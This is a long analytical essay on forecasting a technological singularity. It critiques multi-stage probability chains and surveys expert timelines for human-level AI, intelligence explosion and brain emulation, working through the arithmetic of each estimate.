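The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The multiple stage fallacy* that multiplying the odds of each step, which is meant to correct for overrating a story, often underrates it instead. His main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to get through and given each one 50%, which multiplies to 1.6%. After Trump passed the first four, the remaining two at 50% each would have left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

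A low figure in 2015 may have been reasonable. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, the more likely mistake was to think that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have at best an even chance at each of the last two. Four successes would be strong evidence that the candidate was better than people had thought.

A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of being weak, with a 40% chance of passing each stage, and a 20% chance of being strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage. The chance of passing the first stage is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 50%. The chance of passing all six is 0.8 × 0.4⁶ + 0.2 × 0.9⁶, or about 11%, which is seven times Silver's product. After four successes the candidate is probably strong, and the chance of passing the last two is 72%. The inputs are invented, but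 the model starts from Silver's 50% and ends up close to the market's figure.

Yudkowsky lists two further faults. People leave out alternative routes to the same result, as Nielsen's readers noticed with B. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a writer can make anything look unlikely by adding enough stages, even when the reader supplies the numbers.

The longest chain among the published forecasts discussed here is a good test of these complaints. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance that by 2043 machines will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by that date between about 10% and 45%.

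| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Machines learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots become widespread | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
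| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They anticipate the two main objections, saying that they chose steps general enough to cover most routes and that their figures are conditional. For example, they assume that a world on course for such machines builds chip factories far faster than today's does. The 16% for running costs comes from a small simulation that combines a distribution for the computation needed with one for progress in hardware.

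These answers have some force, but the total is still sensitive to small changes in the ten figures. Their geometric average is about 58%. Raising it to 79% would lift the total from 0.4% to 10%, the bottom of the judges' range, so a modest bias shared by all ten judgements is enough to change the answer by a factor of 25. The definition is also strict, since a machine could surpass human intelligence and improve very fast in a world without cheap robots. A mapmaker therefore can't copy the 0.4% into the row for a direct singularity.

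The blogger Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) was Yudkowsky's worst example, defended the method. His figures were already conditional on the earlier steps, and he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* he adds that thinking through the steps guards against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go smoothly, and that businesses routinely use this method to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, with fairly good results. But businesses can measure each step on real customers, which forecasters of the next century cannot do.

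Kaufman is right that two examples are too few to show that the method usually fails. The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* has better evidence, from a survey of 42 people. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, given that someone builds AGI, and the chance of each of six steps leading to it. The pooled direct answer was 23.2%, and the pooled answers to the six steps multiplied to 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Breaking the question up lowered the odds by roughly a fifth to a quarter, far less than the factor of seven in the candidate example. The survey can't show which answer was closer to the truth, and respondents who gave both answers may have tried to make them agree.

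*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that adding up many alternative routes can cause the reverse problem. If ten separate routes to catastrophe each have a 2% chance and someone estimates each at 5%, the total rises from 20% to 50%, though no single estimate looks unreasonable. A simple sum also counts a future twice if two of the routes occur in it.

### Steps that depend on one another

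Nielsen's formula allows for any connection between the steps, because each probability assumes the previous step has happened. Multiplying ordinary probabilities, perhaps from a different specialist for each step, can give the wrong answer because it treats the steps as unrelated. Suppose three steps have an 80% chance each. The product is 51%, but the true chance that all three happen could be anything from 40% to 80%. It is 80% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 40% if no two ever fail together, because the three 20% failures then cover 60% of the possible futures.

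The steps are often connected in a way that makes the outcome less likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risk of war to rise in a world with AGI, because a country that expects to lose its markets and military power soon might attack. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance, and peace has an 80% chance overall but only 70% in worlds with AGI. The probability of both is then 35%, while multiplying 50% by 80% gives 40%.

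Safeguards that share a weakness are more likely to fail together, which raises the overall risk. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model of AI risk with several layers of protection, in which humanity is lost only if every layer fails. He argues that someone with no idea whether each layer will hold should assign doom a higher probability than first appears warranted, because of how the layers relate to one another. If two unrelated layers each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 25%. If the second layer fails in 80% of the cases where the first one does, that chance rises to 40%.

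### Uncertainty about each step

Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* criticizes chains for a different reason, that people put a single number on each step even when they are very unsure what it should be. The essay uses the survey of 42 people, with questions based on a six-step model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and takes its method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why humanity has seen no aliens. In each of 5,000 simulations, a spreadsheet picked one respondent's answer to each step at random and multiplied the six answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Froolow's headline estimate of the risk is 1.6%, while multiplying the pooled answers gives 18.7%.

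The results are low because one unlikely step can sharply reduce the total, and no later step can raise it again. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a final step at 100% leaves that figure unchanged.

Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% depends on how one averages the simulations. It is a geometric mean of odds, found by multiplying the odds from all the simulations together and taking the corresponding root. Suppose there are two steps, and each one's probability is either 10% or 90%, with equal chances. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, which matches Froolow's picture of many low-risk worlds and a few very dangerous ones. The geometric mean of odds gives about 12.5%, while the ordinary mean is 25%, the same as multiplying the two steps' average probabilities, 50% by 50%.

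A ticket that pays $1 if both steps happen is worth 25 cents to someone who is unsure which of the four worlds is real, so 25% is that person's probability. Uncertainty about the steps does not lower it, provided the steps are unrelated. Froolow acknowledges that the mean and the median of the simulations are both higher than 1.6%. In the comments on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked what could justify a geometric mean over possible worlds. Another replied that it is a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, with a number of exceptions. But the simulations randomly mix different people's answers, so they are not quite anyone's forecasts, and 1.6% is hard to defend as the figure to enter on a map.

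The spread of results also rests on assumptions about structure:

- Every step has to happen for the catastrophe to occur, so there are no alternative routes.
- The answers to different steps are unrelated. If the two steps in the example were always both 10% or both 90%, the mean would be 41% instead of 25%. Froolow calls the method "incredibly brittle" on this point and gives a case that matters for scenario maps: if brain emulation turns out to be the best path to AGI, it may also be easier to give the result human values.
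- Only one AGI ever matters. Containing one may not mean that people can contain the next.
- Disagreement among the respondents is a fair measure of how uncertain the world is.

Froolow merged closely related steps, leaving four, and the headline figure hardly changed. When Froolow varied Carlsmith's own numbers by no more than 1%, the skew disappeared, as it should if real uncertainty causes it. The most useful result is probably the advice to look for evidence that separates safe worlds from dangerous ones. In the two-step example, learning that the first step's probability is 90% raises the total from 25% to 45%, and learning that it is 10% lowers the total to 5%. Froolow thinks the most informative question of this kind is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them.

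### When the model itself may be wrong

Even perfect arithmetic gives only the probability of an event on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a correction. If *X* is the event, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(*X* | unsound) × *P*(unsound).

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second half of the formula, so the reader's overall probability is about a thousand times the report's figure.

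Serious flaws in scientific papers are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny of the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examined a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year. The argument has about 30 steps. If each step had only a 0.01% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is far larger than the estimated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis still found the risk to be very small.

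The correction matters most for very small probabilities, such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4%. Suppose a reader thinks their framework is 80% likely to be sound and would otherwise estimate 20%, which is within the contest judges' range. The corrected figure is 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 4.3%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the framework is wrong. To stay below 1%, this reader would need to be about 97% sure of the framework. If the chain had given 40%, the same doubts would have lowered it only to 36%. Very high estimates also need correcting, but downward.

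The chance that an argument is flawed and the probability of the outcome if it fails are both hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues make the first more manageable by dividing it into three possibilities: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may misapply it, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Anyone can check the multiplication in a ten-step chain within a minute, so most of the doubt about a scenario map concerns the model, which may omit a route or include a poorly judged condition. To estimate the probability if the argument fails, readers can ask what probability they would have given before seeing the argument.

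A second argument helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. The study first argued that any black holes would evaporate. It then argued that any that didn't evaporate would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, which a dangerous black hole would have to do. Finally, it argued that if stable, neutral black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would have destroyed observed stars long ago. A mapmaker could likewise set a step-by-step estimate beside one based on long-run trends, but if both rely on the same guess about computing power, their agreement adds very little.

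## Odds of a direct technological singularity

The probability of a direct singularity is the chance that designed machine intelligence reaches human level before the horizon, and ahead of emulation and enhancement, multiplied by the chance that very fast improvement then follows.

A map that gives only the product of the two probabilities omits the separate estimates behind it. A figure of 27% could come from a forecaster who gives human-level machines a 90% chance of arriving and a 30% chance of improving rapidly if they do, or from one who gives 30% and 90%. If such a machine appeared next year, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 30% and the second's to 90%.

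### Surveys of when human-level machines will arrive

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an early poll taken at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011. The poll drew 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. It defined a human-level machine as one that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Participants named the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

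Answers for the 50% year ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people implied that it would never happen. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt" because the respondents were self-selected by their interest in the subject. The question also covered emulations, which belong in a different row of a first-arrival map.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sought a broader sample for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by writing to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 replied. They gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical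 human", assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

The groups differed less than one might expect. The most-cited authors gave 2050 as their 50% year, and the enthusiasts for general intelligence gave 2040. But the response rate was 65% among the enthusiasts and 10% in the Greek association, so the total leans towards people who already took the idea seriously. The 2075 figure also leaves out the 28 respondents (16.5%) who said the chance of such a machine would never reach 90%. Counting their answers as very late dates would make the median later. Results can also depend heavily on who is asked. In a vote at a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI, which Müller and Bostrom reprint, 41% thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

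*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these surveys, which went to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 replies in the autumn of 2023, a 15% response rate. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

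They asked two questions about full automation. One was when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was when machines could do the same for every *occupation*.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 |
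| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | All tasks, better and more cheaply | 2027 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | All occupations, better and more cheaply | 2037 | 2116 |

The last two rows are 69 years apart at the 50% mark, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, and they don't know the cause. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a hard case first may well have led them to give later dates. Some may also have pictured physical work, or companies adopting the machines, when the question was only about feasibility.

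A second change of wording had a smaller effect. The 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two. For a map that ends in 2100, the choice between tasks and occupations is the more serious problem, because it determines whether the survey supports a first number well above 50% or slightly below it.

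Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the 50% date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. In the previous six years, the date for all tasks had moved by one year.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters now mostly argue about years instead of decades. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts for two milestones. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Only the second resembles human-level machine intelligence, so a scenario map shouldn't list a date for the first under that heading.

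Brendan Halstead, one of three authors on the AI Futures Project update, gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The project's model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, which Halstead thought too confident. For the stronger milestone, readers commenting on the update quoted Daniel Kokotajlo's median as November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027. One of them also wrote that the median forecast for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was February 2033 as of 4 September 2026. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo told an interviewer in July that AI research and development would probably be fully automated by the end of 2028.

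Expert panels have moved in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with good records. In April and May 2026, the panel expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than it had expected nine months earlier. However, this forecast doesn't include a date for human-level machines.

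The project's simplest method shows how much such dates depend on a few inputs. It starts with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest believable value for present uplift. With that value, the excess needs almost nine doublings, and the date moves to spring 2030.

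Kokotajlo got similar dates from two other methods, one extrapolating AI companies' revenue and the other the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and found this reassuring. The agreement deserves some weight, but the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three feed into the same model of how AI research speeds itself up. The project concedes that its authors may have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured their existing views.

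The project's revisions to its forecasts are a reason not to take the months too literally. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a reply to readers of that update, the AI Futures Project showed that a disagreement over how long a task the Automated Coder must be able to handle was enough to shift the date by 14 months.

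These forecasts are also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the chance of something like their "Plan A", a verified deal between the United States and China to prevent runaway AI development, at 5% to 20%. If a reader thinks there is a 15% chance that governments will stop an Automated Coder from arriving by 2030, Halstead's 60% falls to 51%. The condition matters less for a map that ends in 2100, unless the halt is close to permanent.

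### From human level to an intelligence explosion

The second number rests on I. J. Good's feedback loop, which Bostrom turned into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort that one more unit of intelligence takes. Once a system does most of its own design work, optimization power grows roughly in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

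- If it rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year.
- If it stays constant, *dI*/*dt* = *kI*, where *k* is a constant. Growth is exponential, so intelligence doubles at regular intervals.
- If it falls as 1/*I*, *dI*/*dt* = *kI*². Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

Bostrom argued for the last of these. In his version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. No real machine would become infinitely intelligent, so the formula has to fail at some point, and the dispute is over how far growth would get before then.

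Survey estimates of the odds depend heavily on what counts as fast. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions soon after reaching human level. The median answer was 10% for within two years and 75% for within thirty. The most-cited authors said 5% and 50%, and participants in the conferences on general intelligence said 15% and 90%. Extending the period from two years to thirty raised each group's answer at least sixfold, while the answers of these two groups differed by at most a factor of three.

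Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 41% to 60%, the same as in 2016 and 2022, although seven years of rapid progress in AI had brought forward the predicted arrival dates of advanced AI.

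### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that without it the right credence is very low.

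The main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of computer chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies spent vastly more on research. That increase in spending undercuts Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance, which assumed that the effort behind chip progress had been roughly constant.

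The chip figures can also support the case for a singularity. At two years per doubling, the period contains about 21 doublings, so the eighteenfold drop in research productivity means each one took about 15% more effort than the last. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers might multiply as chips improve. If every doubling of the technology also doubled the effective research workforce, each doubling would take less than 60% as long as the one before, and progress would accelerate despite diminishing returns. If a doubling added less than 15% to the workforce, progress would slow down. As Thorstad notes, several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns for this reason.

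So the main question is how much better technology improves the ability to do research. Thorstad noted that in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power had produced at best linear gains in performance, and challenged defenders of the singularity to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate that has since appeared is the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that this length has been doubling about every four months. This answers part of the challenge, but spending on AI was also growing very fast, so the trend doesn't show how much progress AI could make on its own.

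Bottlenecks could also limit how much AI research speeds up. If a process has ten equal parts and nine of them become instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times faster. Research on AI needs chips, electricity and factories as well as ideas, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could speed up at once. Growth also tends to level off when it meets physical limits, and the best transistors are already only about ten atoms across. World population, for example, is expected to level off after its surge in the twentieth century.

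The forecasters who expect an explosion have accounted for some of this. The AI Futures Project's August model includes the time needed to train a new system after each software improvement, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, Halstead gave a 25% chance that the step from automated coding to top-expert level must take at least six months. These changes slow an explosion but don't rule one out. Even the process in which one part in ten can't be sped up can run up to ten times faster, which is roughly the acceleration Grace and colleagues asked about.

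Thorstad's case against growth that continues through several orders of magnitude is persuasive, because small obstacles add up over many rounds. But his very low credence doesn't apply to a scenario map that defines "very fast" as a few years of tenfold faster progress, because that is a much weaker claim.

### Evidence from AI that does AI research

Until recently, people arguing about this had to rely on analogies with drugs and chips. AI companies now measure how much of their own research their models do. Before February 2025, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). According to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October, the share was above 90% in September, and each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

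Research has sped up far less than that. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A note by METR (2026) suggests several reasons for the gap. AI may write longer code for the same function, and much of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Research also depends on computing power, which faster programmers do not supply. The note puts a number on Thorstad's bottleneck with a rough guess that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast.

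Writing code is also only part of research, because someone has to decide what to try. The Next Web reports on an Anthropic experiment that tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In September, Anthropic gave a broader estimate in a post on measuring the pace of AI development: according to ratings by its own models, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

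The 26% figure is easy to overinterpret because Anthropic's models both did the work and rated it, and "led" describes who directed the work, not how fast it went. Even if the figure meant 26% of all research time, and that share became instantaneous, research would go only 1.35 times faster. A tenfold speed-up would need 90%. But the figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so 90% within a few years is quite believable. After that, the hardest tenth of the work would limit the speed of research.

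This evidence makes it much more likely that machines will do nearly all AI research around the time they reach human level, which is the premise of the survey's argument. It is weaker evidence that the argument's conclusion follows from that premise. Leading figures at the companies seem to agree. In a statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced in a newsletter, signatories from most of the major Western AI companies say that those companies may be close to automating AI research and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, computing power is the only remaining limit, but it could still be a tight limit.

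### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the speed of AI research matters as much as either side assumes. In "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that many causal steps lie between a more capable AI and its effects on society. They think benefits and harms arise when people deploy the technology, and that this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself.

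Deployment can be slow when mistakes are costly. The program AlphaZero could master a board game within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. Medicine and economic policy would need experiments on people, and societies will not let AI developers run as many of those as they like. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that more papers on AI do not necessarily bring new ideas. One study of 241 academic subjects found that new ideas have more difficulty gaining attention in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins.

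The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that its forecasts contain no such moment either, only a smooth curve that becomes very steep. Teenagers learn to drive within months, so it attributes the two decades spent on self-driving cars to how much data today's AI needs. The project sees no reason why AI should stop getting better at learning from less data once it matches humans. It also argues that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals were slow to buy AI tools for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions.

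The project has the stronger argument on the second number. Self-improvement requires only AI companies to adopt AI, and Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from almost nothing to 80% in little more than a year. But Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly disputing a later step, which Nielsen called C, in which the world changes beyond recognition. Someone could expect AI to improve explosively inside the companies and still expect hospitals, courts and building sites to change slowly. If a map's "singularity" includes the transformed world, the map needs a third number for this step. With 90% for arrival, 50% for rapid improvement and 40% for transformation, the singularity would have a probability of 18%, compared with 45% without the third step.

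### Multiplying the two numbers

Suppose a map ends in 2100 and defines "very fast" as the survey by Grace and colleagues did, as technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A sceptic about arrival might take the survey's answer about occupations, 50% by 2116, and lower it to 45% for 2100. A believer might say 90%, leaving 10% for a ruinous war, a lasting halt or the earlier arrival of emulation or enhancement. For the second number, a reader convinced by Thorstad might say 2% and one who sides with the AI Futures Project might say 80%, though neither Thorstad nor the Project gave these figures.

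| Reader | Human-level machines by 2100 | Very fast improvement, given that | Direct singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical about both | 45% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Sceptical only about fast improvement | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Sceptical only about arrival | 45% | 80% | 36% |
| Believes in both | 90% | 80% | 72% |

Changing the first number doubles the result, while changing the second multiplies it by 40. The 45% is also hard to defend now, because it comes from a 2023 survey and forecasts made in 2026 give dates decades earlier. So nearly all the remaining disagreement over a map of the whole century is about the second number. The first would matter much more in a map that ended in 2030.

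A reader who sets the second number at 50%, the middle of the survey's range, gets 45% for the whole case. A reader who can't decide between Thorstad's 2% and the AI Futures Project's 80%, and weights them equally, should use their average, 41%, which gives 37% for the whole case. In relative terms, that is much closer to the believer's answer than to the sceptic's. Ord and colleagues described the same effect for very small risks.

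The reader who is sceptical only about fast improvement gives 88% to a century in which designed machines reach human level and then improve at an ordinary pace. This future needs its own row, because a map that left it in the residual case would show that reader's most likely outcome as "none of these".

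## Odds that brain emulation or biological enhancement comes first

Brain emulation could well arrive this century and still have little chance of arriving first. To estimate that chance, a forecaster needs possible arrival dates for both emulation and designed machine intelligence, and then has to work out how often emulation would come first. Biological enhancement needs the same comparison, with an extra delay because enhanced children have to grow up.

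### When emulation could arrive

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that emulation needs enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a scanner that can record a human brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. Nobody knows when all of these will be in place, so the model draws random values for them, works out an arrival date, and repeats the process 100,000 times. Each run has six steps:

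1. *Resolution.* The model draws the level of detail an emulation needs, which could be as coarse as whole neurons or as fine as individual proteins. Most draws fall near detailed electrophysiology, meaning the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron, because a workshop of specialists had favoured that level.
2. *Computing need.* The level of detail determines how many components the program has to simulate and how much computation each one takes. Together these give the processing power for one brain running in real time.
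3. *Budget.* The project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing. A budget of $1 million to $10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
4. *Hardware trend.* The model fits an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to a random resample of historical data on computing power per dollar. Hardware is ready in the year when the budget buys enough of it.
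5. *Scanning.* Serious research starts at a random date within 30 years. A working scanner follows after about a decade, with a standard deviation of ten years.
6. *Neuroscience.* Work on interpreting the scans starts at the same time, but its duration has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg considered this the hardest part to estimate.

Emulation arrives when the last of the three technologies does:

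*T*(emulation) = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience)).

Suppose research starts in 2025, the scanner works in 2037, affordable hardware exists by 2049, and neuroscientists can interpret the scans by 2058. Emulation then arrives in 2058, and a better scanner or a bigger budget would not have brought it forward.

Emulation arrived in 80% of the runs. Of those, 2.4% had it before 2040, a quarter by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. In the other 20% of runs, hardware levelled off before it was good enough for emulation.

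Emulation has an even chance of arriving by about 2072 if the failed runs are counted. By then, 62.5% of the successful runs have reached emulation, which is half of all runs. The 2064 date counts only the successful runs.

Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The order affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for computers that can run a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, and by then computers might be able to run many copies at once. In some of Sandberg's runs, $1 million would have paid for billions of emulations on the first day, though he was unsure how seriously to take such cases.

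### How far the model depends on its hardware curve

The 20% failure rate depends heavily on the choice of data. When Sandberg used an older data set, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, 51% of the runs never reached adequate hardware. In the runs that succeeded, emulation arrived slightly earlier, with 10% of them succeeding before 2040 and half by 2059. But fewer than half of all runs produced an emulation, so its estimated probability with this data set stays below 50% at any date.

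Sandberg also tried an exponential curve, and the median date for emulation moved later, to 2115, even though an exponential never levels off. The exponential followed the slow long-run trend in the data, while the S-shaped curves reflected faster growth after 2000. Even in the main version, the 90% interval for computing power per dollar in 2100 spans about 37 powers of ten.

The differences between Sandberg's versions are large for a map that ends in 2100. The main version gives emulation about a 72% chance by then (Sandberg leaves roughly 10% of arrivals for later centuries), the Nordhaus version at most 49%, and the exponential version less than 25%. Sandberg thought that the alternatives did not change the conclusions drastically, which is fair if the conclusion is that emulation might go from negligible to important within a few decades.

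All three figures also apply only if emulation is possible. It won't be if scans can't capture what matters or if no computer can reproduce what brains do, and Sandberg didn't estimate the chance of that. The model also leaves out the cost of electricity, although most of its emulations use much more energy than a living brain and a few use more than the world's electricity supply. Sandberg described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses and recommended "a great deal of salt". Its main value is that other people can replace a guess they disagree with and see how the results change.

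### From dates to odds of coming first

To turn the dates into odds, a mapmaker can divide the century into intervals, multiply the chance that emulation arrives in each interval by the chance that machine intelligence has not arrived yet, and add up the products.

The table does this with two sets of dates for machine intelligence. The first uses the median answers from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 poll, which gave a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. The second is illustrative but closer to 2026 forecasts, with a 50% chance by 2032 and 90% by 2045. The remaining 10% is spread evenly between 2045 and 2100.

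| Emulation arrives | Chance, if hardware suffices | No machine intelligence yet (2011 poll) | Product | No machine intelligence yet (recent dates) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 2.4% | 77% | 1.9% | 41% | 1.0% |
| 2040–2053 | 22.6% | 56% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| 2053–2064 | 25% | 47% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| 2064–2080 | 25% | 41% | 10.3% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| 2080–2100 | 15% | 34% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
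| Sum (before rounding) | 90% | | 41.6% | | 6.6% |

Each row uses the poll's chance of machine intelligence at the middle of its interval (2035 for the first), estimated by drawing straight lines between the known dates. For example, the middle of the third interval is 8.5 years after 2050. The poll's chance rises by 40 percentage points over the hundred years from 2050 to 2150, so in those 8.5 years it rises from 50% to 53.4%. That leaves a 46.6% chance that machine intelligence has not yet arrived, and 25% of 46.6% is 11.7%.

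Hardware is adequate in only 80% of runs, so both sums fall by a fifth. The probability that emulation comes first is then about 33% using the poll's dates for AI and about 5% using the recent ones. The emulation assumptions are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the change in AI forecasts.

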